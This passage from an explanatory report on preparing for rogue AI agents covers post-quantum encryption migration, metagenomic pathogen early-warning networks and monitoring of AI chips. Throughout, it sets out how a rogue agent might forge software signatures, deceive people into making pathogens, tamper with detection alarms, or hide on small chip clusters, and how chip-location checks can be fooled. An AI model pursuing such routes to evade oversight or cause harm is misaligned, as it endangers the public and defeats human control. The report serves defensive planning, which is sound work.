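| 2030 | Federal agencies, for key agreement in their most important systems |
| 2031 | Federal agencies, for signatures in those systems |
| 2035 | Federal agencies, for everything else |

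The federal dates come from *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), which describes an executive order that President Trump signed in June. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports instead that the order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. If agencies take until 2035, they will finish 19 years after NIST's first call and 11 years after the standards were published.

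Adoption is furthest along in web browsing. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that post-quantum key agreement protected over half of the traffic to its network from people, rather than bots, in October 2025. The share was over 65 percent in April 2026 and is now 73 percent, a rise of at most 23 percentage points in 13 months. At that pace, it would reach 100 percent in about March 2028, but adoption usually slows near the end.

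The 73 percent covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Cloudflare's connection to the website's own server may use older encryption. All the connections in the 73 percent also still use an older signature to prove the website's identity.

Other uses of encryption are at very different stages. According to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already support ML-KEM, while ML-DSA is only beginning to appear in software and certificate signing. Cloudflare (2026) reports that private links between company offices lagged for years, and it made post-quantum encryption for them generally available in April. Comparable figures for embedded devices and government systems are hard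 to find.

### What officials disclosed in December

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately told the owners, operators and vendors of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. British officials confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

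The agencies did not name the companies or algorithms, or describe how an attack would work. The NSA also did not say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

Rumors that AI has broken RSA are unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken or weakened. The agency suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot upgrade yet, which would be strange advice if it thought RSA was broken. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

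Elliptic curves are a more open question. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA wants operators to find and remove those curves but still tolerates RSA and a larger curve for some uses. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that earlier NSA guidance already specified the same larger curve and RSA keys, so the advisory's list would look much the same without a new attack. Valsorda may be right, but he is inferring this from the advisory's wording.

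If he is right, the deadline for defenders changes. Planners designed the migration to protect against large quantum computers, which a rogue agent can't use until someone builds one. But an agent might be able to exploit a mathematical weakness in elliptic curves on ordinary rented machines. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who was briefed on the matter, said the researchers had given industry time to act before any techniques become public. However, another AI system could make the same discovery independently, and the warning itself suggests that there is something to find.

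AISI's lag of four to seven months for open-weight models applies to hacking, and the lag for this kind of mathematics could be quite different. If it were the same, counting from the announcement, open-weight models would catch up between April and July 2027, years before most of the deadlines in the table. They would catch up later if the discoveries came from unreleased models.

Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the government within hours. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) gives their full response, two sentences urging organizations to adopt NIST's algorithms as soon as possible. The next day, Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for a complete migration from 2029 to 2027. If it meets the new target, its April roadmap allowed well over a year more than was strictly necessary. The new target applies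 only to Cloudflare's own products and infrastructure, not to the websites it serves.

### A possible weakness in the replacement

Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the attack. The company had shared the work on November 16 with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of outside cryptographers that advises on how to disclose such results.

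Both standards use *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical hard problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given location. The standards use grids with extra algebraic structure, which makes the algorithms more efficient. As Ryan explains, the best practical attacks don't use this structure. Anthropic's attack does, and the computation it needs grows much more slowly as the structured blocks get larger.

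An invented example shows how such an attack can be a major advance and still be useless in practice. Suppose that the old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps on blocks of size *n*, and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ *n*)²):

| Block size *n* | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4,096 |

The new attack is far better at the largest size, but neither attack is feasible there. At the smallest size, the old attack is still much faster.

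The real standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are in a similar position to the table's first row. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that both always use blocks of size 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks, so they never reach the sizes where the new attack has an advantage. The attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even their weakest versions. It also needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic's researchers found no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

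CIRG still expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. In the example, reducing the 16 to 2 would make the new attack as fast as the old one at size 256, and reducing it to 1 would reduce the attack to 2^64 steps. A comparable improvement to the real attack may not be possible. Anthropic says it is somewhat less confident in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. NIST (2026) reviewed the work and remains confident in its standards, but wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI is advancing so quickly.

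The world may therefore have to replace the new encryption before it has finished installing it. Stopping the migration to wait for certainty would be worse, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. CIRG recommends several precautions instead:

- **Stronger settings:** organizations should choose the highest security level that each application can support.
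- **Hybrids:** a system can combine two algorithms that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.
- **Agility:** engineers should design systems so that they can quickly replace one algorithm with another.
- **More standards:** NIST should approve algorithms with more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

Agility, the ability to replace algorithms easily, probably affects the required time most. NIST took eight years to go from its first call for algorithms to its first standards, so a new search begun in 2026 would end in 2034 at the same pace. Some alternatives already exist, since one of the 2024 signature standards doesn't use lattices and neither does the backup NIST has since chosen for key agreement. But organizations would still have to install them. A company that had built its systems for easy replacement might do so in an ordinary update,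 while others would have to repeat much of the migration.

Hurrying is also risky. The day before the NSA's warning, Ryan advised organizations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake during a rushed change of keys or algorithms was more likely to expose their data than the new attack was.

### Quick steps and slow ones

Key agreement was relatively quick to replace because a few companies control much of the software at both ends. Cloudflare turned the replacement on by default, so its customers did not have to change any settings, as heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* notes. Browsers gained support through automatic updates. Most of the people in the 73 percent probably never noticed. Even so, the share took three years from Cloudflare's launch to pass half.

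Certificates take longer to replace. A *certificate* is a file in which a trusted organization uses its signature to vouch for a website's key. Browsers usually receive a chain of certificates with several signatures. Post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones, so using them in existing chains would add a lot of data to the start of a visit.

Cloudflare has tested an alternative with Chrome. The issuer adds many certificates to a shared log, then signs a single summary of the whole log. Each website sends only a short proof that its certificate is in the log, and browsers can fetch the signed summary separately and reuse it. GeekRadar reports that the technical standard is still a draft. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue these certificates by the end of March 2027, but needs approval before Chrome will trust them.

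New signatures also give full protection only once browsers and devices refuse the old ones. Until then, an attacker who can forge an old signature can still use it. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* notes that defenders have to disable the vulnerable methods, not just add new ones. A browser maker that disabled the old methods today would cut its users off from most of the web. Key agreement protects each connection as soon as both ends upgrade, but much of the benefit of new signatures comes when the migration is nearly complete.

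A rogue agent that could forge digital signatures could disguise its code as a software update for every device that trusts the old signature method. Cloudflare's Bas Westerbaan, quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Cloudflare Resets Post-Quantum Roadmap to 2029* (2026), now calls replacing signatures the top priority and advises upgrading long-lived keys first. He expects the work to take "years, not months", because organizations depend on suppliers who have suppliers of their own.

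Many organizations also don't know where they use the old algorithms. The NSA's six-step guidance starts with an inventory, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). AI tools can search an organization's own code for RSA, but they can't inspect the inside of a supplier's sealed device. Speeding up the search also does little to shorten the whole transition if most of the time goes into replacing equipment.

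Embedded devices may take the longest. A factory controller, for example, may check each update against a key that its maker built into the chip. If the chip cannot handle the new signatures, the owner has to replace or isolate the device. Hurst points out that operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep equipment running for decades.

Procurement rules can stop the problem from growing. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems have to use quantum-resistant algorithms, but the rule doesn't cover equipment already in use. A device bought in December 2026 that lasts twenty years will be in use until 2046. Organizations that are slow to upgrade may keep such devices even longer.

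### Data that someone has already recorded

Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a way to break the encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Upgrading a network's encryption protects later traffic, but not traffic that attackers have already recorded.

For secrets, the migration therefore has to finish long before the attack arrives. Let *Y* be the number of years the information has to stay secret and *B* the time until someone can break the old encryption. With *R* again as the required time, the last message sent the old way is safe only if:

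*R* + *Y* < *B*

The cryptographer Michele Mosca popularized a test that adds the time needed to upgrade encryption to the time the data must stay private. If a hospital needs four years to upgrade and its records must stay private for 30, the old encryption has to hold for more than 34 years. Signatures are usually less demanding, because forging one years later is of little use if nobody still accepts it.

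A rogue agent could steal an archive of encrypted data that a government or criminal group recorded before the agent existed, so a defensive head start that begins today cannot remove this risk. Owners can make some of the recorded data useless, for example by changing every password that crossed the network before the upgrade, but they can't do that for medical records or the names of informants.

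## A global early-warning system for pathogens

An early-warning system for disease may have to find a pathogen that nobody has seen before, whereas organizations replacing their encryption know which algorithms to remove. But neither project depends on new AI, so governments can start building the early-warning system during the warning period.

Engineered pathogens are among the threats because a rogue AI agent could start a pandemic without direct harm to itself, at least while people kept its computers running. It would need people or automated laboratories for the physical work, but it could hire or deceive them. Lack of knowledge is also becoming less of an obstacle. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* describes a test of advanced virology skills, with 322 questions written by 57 experts, on which the best AI models outperformed the vast majority of experts.

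Answering questions is easier than doing experiments, so this overstates what a model can do alone. But the nonprofit SecureBio expects the number of people who can make and release dangerous pathogens to grow quickly, and misuse by people may well come before any attack by a rogue agent. A warning system would work the same way in both cases. It would also catch natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks, so governments have good reason to build one even if they think rogue agents are unlikely.

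### From a sample to a decision

Most monitoring relies on PCR, a test that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR is sensitive, but the laboratory has to decide in advance what to look for. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so the laboratory doesn't have to choose a target.

Sewage testing in Wisconsin detected one of two unrelated measles cases and missed the other. On February 5, 2026, state officials found measles in sewage from a town's treatment plant and learned of a confirmed patient later the same day, according to *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*. The test did not detect a variant behind 5 to 10 percent of US measles cases in 2025, according to AHA (2026), the American Hospital Association's news service. Measles is one of the best-known viruses, and a test designed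 for known viruses could miss a new one entirely.

The main American attempt at something broader is CASPER, a network of university and nonprofit laboratories. It grew out of the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which researchers founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2021 and which is now called SecureBio Detection. A system of this kind works in six steps:

1. **Sampling.** Staff at a treatment plant collect sewage from a whole city. Other programs swab travelers' noses, drain wastewater from aircraft or use samples from patients.
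2. **Extraction.** A laboratory concentrates the viruses and separates out their genetic material.
3. **Sequencing.** A machine reads about a billion short fragments per sample. It reads each fragment from both ends, so researchers count "read pairs".
4. **Analysis.** Software compares the fragments with known genomes and raises an alert if it finds a dangerous one. It also looks for *chimeras*, fragments that join pieces of genetic material not normally found together, which can be a sign of engineering.
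5. **Confirmation.** A laboratory runs a targeted test for the suspected pathogen, and investigators look for harmless explanations.
6. **Decision.** Health officials decide whether to warn hospitals, test people or restrict travel.

Sewage covers people who never see a doctor, but viruses make up a tiny part of it, so finding a rare one takes a lot of sequencing. Nasal swabs contain much more virus, and the main cost is collecting them. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* estimates that daily swabs would be about twice as sensitive as weekly sewage samples for a virus that sheds like the one that causes COVID-19. Patients are the easiest people to sample, but they come to a clinic only once they feel ill.

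CASPER's first large data release covers December 2023 to December 2025. According to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), it contains 1.2 trillion read pairs from 1,206 samples, taken at 27 sites that together serve 13 million people in nine states. The network detected bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle, as well as West Nile virus and measles.

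SecureBio (2026) reported in March that CASPER had detected measles 21 times. One detection came from a single infected person in an area with more than a million residents. SecureBio does not know how many other measles cases the network missed, so that detection does not show how sensitive the network normally is.

The fastest result so far took seven days. CASPER's partners collected a sample on March 9, 2026, and told a local health department on March 16 that they had found measles in it. SecureBio thinks it can reduce this to five days, and eventually to three with a lot more money. AI models now handle the clear-cut alerts, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80 percent.

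Confirming what a detection means can be harder than making it. During last summer's soccer World Cup, the company Biobot Analytics and Baylor College of Medicine monitored sewage at 14 US sites serving about 14 million people, using a method that captures more than 3,000 known viruses. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that the team found rubella at one site. The amount stayed flat, whereas an outbreak would normally grow or fade, and the genome matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. The team then learned that a facility in the same sewer area made rubella products. The facility was the likely source, but nobody had a validated sewage test for rubella to confirm this.

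The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *CASPER* reports a similar case, an engineered cytomegalovirus that came from vaccine research near one of CASPER's sites. Both cases are encouraging because they show that sequencing can find viruses that came from a laboratory, but they also show that an engineered sequence is not proof of an attack. The chimera search works only for viruses on a watch list, although a reply in the discussion of *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* notes that adding another virus takes very few resources.

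False alarms would become a serious problem in a large network. If 1,000 sites each sent a sample every week and 1 sample in 10,000 gave a false alarm, officials would face about five false alarms a year. A government that had closed an airport over one would probably hesitate the next time. Biobot told its partners about worrying results in under 12 hours on average, but health departments wanted to know how much to trust a faint signal and how to explain it to the public.

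A rogue agent that broke into the network could also invent alarms or delete real ones. Laboratories should therefore keep part of each physical sample, so that someone else can repeat the test on separate equipment.

### How many people are infected before the alarm

Researchers usually express sensitivity as *cumulative incidence* at detection, meaning the share of people who have caught the pathogen by then, including those who have recovered. The published estimates differ widely:

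- **2 percent of residents**, for a virus that sheds like influenza A, with three large sequencing runs of sewage a week, according to *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System*.
- **0.2 percent of residents**, the threshold given in the discussion of *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses*.
- **0.04 percent of air travelers**, for wastewater from aircraft at six US airports, in Grimm's proposal for a federal system.
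- **0.015 percent of air travelers**, for nasal swabs at 20 US airports, in the same proposal.

All four are estimates that assume different viruses and budgets. Travelers are also not typical of the population. Among the 13 million people in CASPER's areas, 2 percent would be 260,000 infections and 0.2 percent would be 26,000.

Even the 2 percent figure is more a goal than an achieved level. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave the Observatory $3 million to reach three large runs a week, which produce about 75 billion read pairs. CASPER's release averages less than a sixth of that per week, though the network was still adding sites during those two years.

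Better sensitivity buys time. If infections double every *D* days, detecting an outbreak when it is *k* times smaller gains:

*D* × log₂(*k*) days

If the threshold fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the alarm would come about 17 days earlier, assuming infections double every five days. A tenfold increase in infections takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings, and 3.3 × 5 days is about 17 days.

A model in the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Cost Estimate* (2024) shows what those 17 days would cost. Let *q* be the cumulative incidence at which the alarm should sound and *t* the delay between sampling and result. For a given virus and sampling schedule, the amount of sequencing needed is proportional to:

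(1 / *q*) × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Catching an outbreak when it is ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as much sequencing. Based on the Observatory's grant, that would cost about $30 million a year instead of $3 million. The second factor is how much the outbreak grows before results arrive. With a five-day doubling time, it grows 2.6-fold in seven days but only 1.5-fold in three, so cutting the turnaround from seven days to three has the same benefit as increasing sequencing 1.7-fold.

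The calculation changes for a pathogen that spreads slowly:

| Doubling time | Time gained by detecting a tenfold smaller outbreak | Growth during a seven-day turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 17 days | 2.6-fold |
| 30 days | 100 days | 1.2-fold |
| 180 days | 20 months | 1.03-fold |

For a slow pathogen, fast results matter much less and sensitivity matters much more.

A long delay before symptoms is even more dangerous, because it defeats the ordinary warning system, in which doctors notice unusual patients. Suppose infections double every 30 days and nobody feels ill for a year. By the time the hundredth patient falls ill, infections have grown about 4,600-fold since that patient was infected, to roughly 460,000. If infections doubled every five days and symptoms appeared after five days, there would be 200 infections at that point.

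If the slow outbreak were confined to CASPER's areas, a system with a 2 percent threshold would raise the alarm only about 25 days before the hundredth patient fell ill. A 0.2 percent threshold would extend that to about four months. Doctors might need far more than a hundred patients to recognize a new disease, so the real advantage could be larger. However, some slow pathogens may barely reach sewage. Partly for this reason, SecureBio has studied monitoring the blood supply, and it thinks a comprehensive system would need more than sewage and swabs.

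### What governments run today

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began coordinating sewage monitoring in 2020. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's coverage grew from about 12 percent of the population, served by 295 sites, to about 45 percent in 2023. Coverage then stopped growing. By June 2026, about 1,300 sites served 144 million people, or roughly 42 percent of the population, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026).

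This system looks for pathogens on a preset list. By the end of 2024 it accepted data on 31 targets, and the CDC currently publishes results for six. Grimm wrote that CDC funding was limited to targeted tests, which left metagenomic sequencing largely unfunded.

Even the targeted system has no permanent budget and has been running on money that Congress approved in 2021. A scientific society asked for at least $120 million for 2027 just to keep it at about the same level. *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* (Ladyzhets, 2026) reported that data from about 200 sites would be interrupted while the CDC awarded a new contract.

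Grimm proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal metagenomic system. Of this, $44 million would pay for swabbing travelers, $26 million for sequencing samples from patients whose ordinary tests found nothing, and $10 million for testing aircraft wastewater. Results would be ready within one to two days.

Britain is somewhat further along in combining the two approaches. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) runs PRISM, a sewage-testing program that covers about 25 million people in England. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) says the program could reach this scale because the country already collected sewage samples to look for polio. PRISM tests for a list of common viruses and also for anything else in the sample. It received £3 million for its next phase, but it is not yet a permanent service, and UKHSA still has to check how reliable the new methods are. The agency is also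 developing untargeted sequencing of patient samples in a separate program, mSCAPE. Cooke notes in *Preparing for the unknown* that such systems so far exist only on a small scale.

| Program | People covered | What it looks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national system | 144 million | Listed pathogens | No permanent budget |
| PRISM (England) | 25 million | Listed pathogens, plus untargeted testing | Not yet permanent |
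| Biobot at the World Cup | 14 million | More than 3,000 known viruses | Ten weeks in 2026 |
| CASPER (US) | 13 million | Any genetic material, with a focus on viruses | Pilot, largely on charitable grants |

Dozens of countries now monitor sewage in some form, according to Barron's *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity*. But many homes in poorer countries have no sewer connection, so monitoring there needs other samples, such as water from open drains or swabs from clinics.

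The worldwide campaign against polio already has people who collect and test such samples, and other countries could build on it as England did. But Pandora Report (2025) describes a 30 percent cut to the campaign's budget for 2026 and a $1.7 billion shortfall through 2029, although the campaign plans to prioritize surveillance. Health and development programs in 29 countries could also lose more than $4 billion from the US government and the Global Fund by 2029, according to CIDRAP's *Quick takes*.

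International coordination has barely begun. The University of Bath's *Global initiative will harness wastewater as an early warning system* (2026) announces one day of worldwide sampling on March 31, 2027.

### How long worldwide coverage would take

Nobody has built a global metagenomic network, so the durations in the two right-hand columns of this table are all inferences from smaller programs, not published forecasts. They assume that governments decide now to monitor the main cities and airports in most countries.

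| What has to be in place | Evidence | Rich countries (inferred) | Most of the world (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | The US targeted system took about three years to reach 45% of people | 2–3 years | 5–10 years |
| Staff | SecureBio put its work on bacteria in swabs on hold because it lacked capacity | 2–4 years | 5–10 years |
| Funding | US money from 2021 is running out without a permanent replacement | 1–2 years | 2–5 years |
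| Data-sharing agreements | By the end of 2024, only ten US health departments sent in data automatically | 1–3 years | 3–8 years |
| Trust | Health departments are unsure what an alert means | 2–5 years | Too uncertain to estimate |

Governments can work on all five at once, so the total time depends on the slowest one. That suggests three to five years in rich countries and five to ten years or more in most of the world. Both estimates are far longer than the leads that top AI systems have held, which have lasted months.

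The estimate for rich-country laboratories is close to Grimm's, who thinks the United States could build its system in two to three years. Building faster may be hard, because the US targeted system grew during a pandemic, with emergency money. CASPER, which grew without that urgency, reached 13 million people in about two years of sampling. At that pace, it would need another 20 years to match the 144 million in the national system. This is also an inference, and a large grant could make it obsolete.

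Some of the delay comes from reporting results, which new equipment doesn't speed up. In the US targeted system, half of the samples were tested within two to three days of collection, but the results typically took another four days to reach the CDC's database. Most health departments were still uploading files by hand. Automating the uploads is much cheaper than buying faster sequencing machines.

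Agreements between countries are harder, because a country that reports an outbreak may suffer for it. After South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many governments quickly banned flights from southern Africa. A health minister who remembers this may want to withhold sequencing data until the evidence is clearer. Governments could agree in advance to help a country that reports early, with money or the first vaccine doses, but they would have to keep their word during a crisis.

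A warning needs much less coverage than a software patch, because detecting a pathogen in one city is enough to warn everyone else. A pathogen that threatens the whole world has to travel, so airports are good places to look. If the United States can equip 20 airports in two to three years, other countries with major airports could probably do the same. This suggests that a thin global network is possible in about three years, though that too is an inference. Such a network would probably detect a pandemic eventually, but a region without monitoring could have a large outbreak first.

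Adding a known pathogen to an existing network is faster still. The number of US sites testing for H5 bird flu rose from 25 in 2023 to 551 in 2024. This is a good reason to build the network before knowing which pathogens it will need to detect.

### Whether anyone can act on a warning

An early warning saves lives only if someone can respond to it, and the capacity to respond has been shrinking in the United States. Abramsky (2026) reports in *Experts Sound the Alarm* that states and localities have lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025. CIDRAP's *95% of CDC workers say Americans will die because of federal cuts* reports that 99 percent of CDC staff surveyed said the agency was unprepared for a pandemic or other public health emergency. Matus and Harrison, who build warning systems, conclude from the World Cup program that the technology works and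 that the response now needs more investment.

The most ambitious plan for a faster response is the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for initial approval and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a new threat. For COVID-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genome and Britain's approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. One of the mission's main backers is CEPI, which Tessa and Anemone (2025) describe in *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* as a global partnership to speed up vaccine development.

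Against a fast pathogen, even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late if nothing else slowed the spread. If infections double every five days, 100 days allows 20 doublings, or about a million-fold increase. Almost everyone would have been exposed before the vaccine arrived, whether the alarm came at 260,000 infections or at 26,000. In this case, the objection that warning is useless without response is correct.

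But suppose masks, testing and other measures lengthen the doubling time to 20 days. Infections then grow 32-fold in 100 days, so an outbreak of 260,000 reaches about 8.3 million, and one of 26,000 reaches about 830,000. Detecting the outbreak 17 days earlier now prevents about 7.5 million infections. Early warning and response each make the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to finish one before starting the other.

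A slow pathogen gives vaccines a better chance. If infections double every 30 days, they grow only tenfold during the 100-day wait for a vaccine, so detecting the outbreak at a tenth of the size makes up for the entire wait. But some slow viruses are hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of research.

The work that makes 100 days possible has to happen before the outbreak. Scientists need to have tested vaccines against related viruses, so that they only have to adapt one. Factories need to be regularly making other products, under contracts that let governments switch them to the new vaccine. Regulators and hospitals need to agree on trial plans, and governments on who gets the first doses. Most people would still be unvaccinated at the 100-day deadline, because producing and delivering billions of doses would take many more months.

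Diagnostic tests would be needed sooner, to find out who is infected. PCR suits this because laboratories can run huge numbers of tests once they know the target. SecureBio is discussing ways to shorten the time between identifying a new threat and having a validated PCR test. Laboratories would need to stock spare machines and chemicals, since the bird flu expansion took place over a year and a fast pandemic would allow only weeks.

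Protective equipment works even before anyone has identified the pathogen, as long as people know how it spreads. The priority would be tightly fitting respirators for the workers who keep hospitals, power, water and food supplies running. In early 2020, hospitals around the world tried to buy masks at once, and many ran out. A government therefore has to buy the respirators beforehand, fit them to the workers and store them nearby. Reusable models help because one can last a worker for months. We infer that buying them could take a year or two, assuming manufacturers get firm orders.

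Indoor air disinfection is the defense that depends least on early warning. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles, and ultraviolet light can disable the microbes in them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 1.5 others. If cleaner air prevents 40 percent of those infections, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks, even if nobody has noticed it. If each person would normally infect three others, the same equipment would only slow the outbreak, but that would still give vaccine makers more time.

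Nobody could equip a country's schools, offices and hospitals in the 17 days gained from a more sensitive alarm. Building owners first need safety and performance standards, trained installers and a reason to spend the money, and many will wait until their next renovation. Judging by how slowly buildings change, broad coverage would probably take a decade or more. A government could protect hospitals, airports and the control rooms of essential services much sooner, perhaps within two or three years. This estimate is also an inference, but these buildings are few enough to list, and many have maintenance staff who could start by installing better filters.

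## Monitoring the world's AI chips

Disease surveillance would catch one weapon a rogue agent might use. Governments could also try to deny the agent *compute*, which means the specialized chips that run AI models and the processing those chips provide. An agent needs chips to run, and more of them to run extra copies of itself or train a better successor. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, points out that an agent's capability grows with its compute, unlike a human adversary's. An agent that gains chips can therefore use them to gain more.

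Chips are also much easier to keep track of than software. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy over an ordinary gigabit connection. Nobody can copy a chip, and only a few factories make the advanced ones. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

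Governments that watched every large data center could probably stop an agent from training a frontier-sized successor, but they could easily miss an agent that was only running. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Kimi K3, for example, needs at least 64 chips to run.

Monitoring involves finding out where chips are, finding out what they run, and being able to stop them. Most current laws and tools deal only with location, because their purpose is to stop smuggling to China. Location checks would not detect a rogue agent on a hacked server in Virginia, because the chips would be where they are supposed to be.

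### Where the chips are

Sales records become unreliable as chips are resold. Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users and others through server builders and distributors, who pass many of them on to small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks of export documents as the least effective way to locate chips, because a moderately capable smuggler can forge the documents. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for about 7,000 installations of a model like Kimi K3, at 64 chips each.

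*Location verification* uses a chip's response time to work out how far away it could be. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in ordinary optical fiber, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 400 kilometers of the server. A slow reply reveals little about the chip's location, because the network may be congested.

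IAPS, the think tank that first proposed the method in detail, judged in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that it was feasible and fairly cheap to do in software. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Engineers have built a rough prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip.

The method only works when a chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot locate one stored in a warehouse or in transit on a ship. Smugglers can delay replies to hide where a chip is. They can also use fast private cables to fool a verifier who assumes ordinary internet speeds, or take over a landmark server. A dense network of landmarks and a central register of chips would make these tricks harder.

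Inspectors can visit the data center instead, but they can be fooled there too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the men replaced the missing servers with dummies that had copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines work. Video inspections are cheaper, but an AI-generated feed could show chips that are no longer there.

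Avellar and Grunewald suggest a simpler test. A regulator picks a serial number at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If the chip has left the country, it probably won't get back in time. The request would be a small burden on the owner, because data centers already swap out broken chips.

Large data centers are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. But satellite images will not show 64 chips in a closet.

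### What the chips run

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already know who most of their customers are. They can check a customer's identity and owners, and ask whether the business plausibly needs so many chips. An audit could also estimate how much computing each customer has used:

computing used = peak speed × share of peak speed used × time × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 64 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40 percent of that speed. The chips would perform about 6.6 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or roughly 7,500 times as many. Auditors could easily spot a training run of that size on one company's servers, but a rogue agent running on 64 chips would look like any other small customer. A customer can also split a large job among several cloud companies,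 which would have to share their records to detect it.

Chips could do some of this counting themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the options, notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. A more ambitious design adds a second processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything the AI chip does. Nobody has built a working prototype of this kind of metering.

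*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring AI chips from outside, on the cables that connect a cluster to the world. Optical splitters copy the traffic, and the monitoring system keeps *hashes* of it, short codes that change if the data changes. An inspector can later check the hashes against the work the operator has declared. A separate gateway device removes hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of the data. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Installing such devices in data centers around the world, and getting the owners to agree, would take far longer.

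### Stopping them

A cloud company can already cut off a customer's access to any chip it rents out by suspending their account. Chips in a private data center are harder to stop from outside. Someone has to persuade or force the owner to unplug them, unless the chips have a built-in mechanism that can stop them from running.

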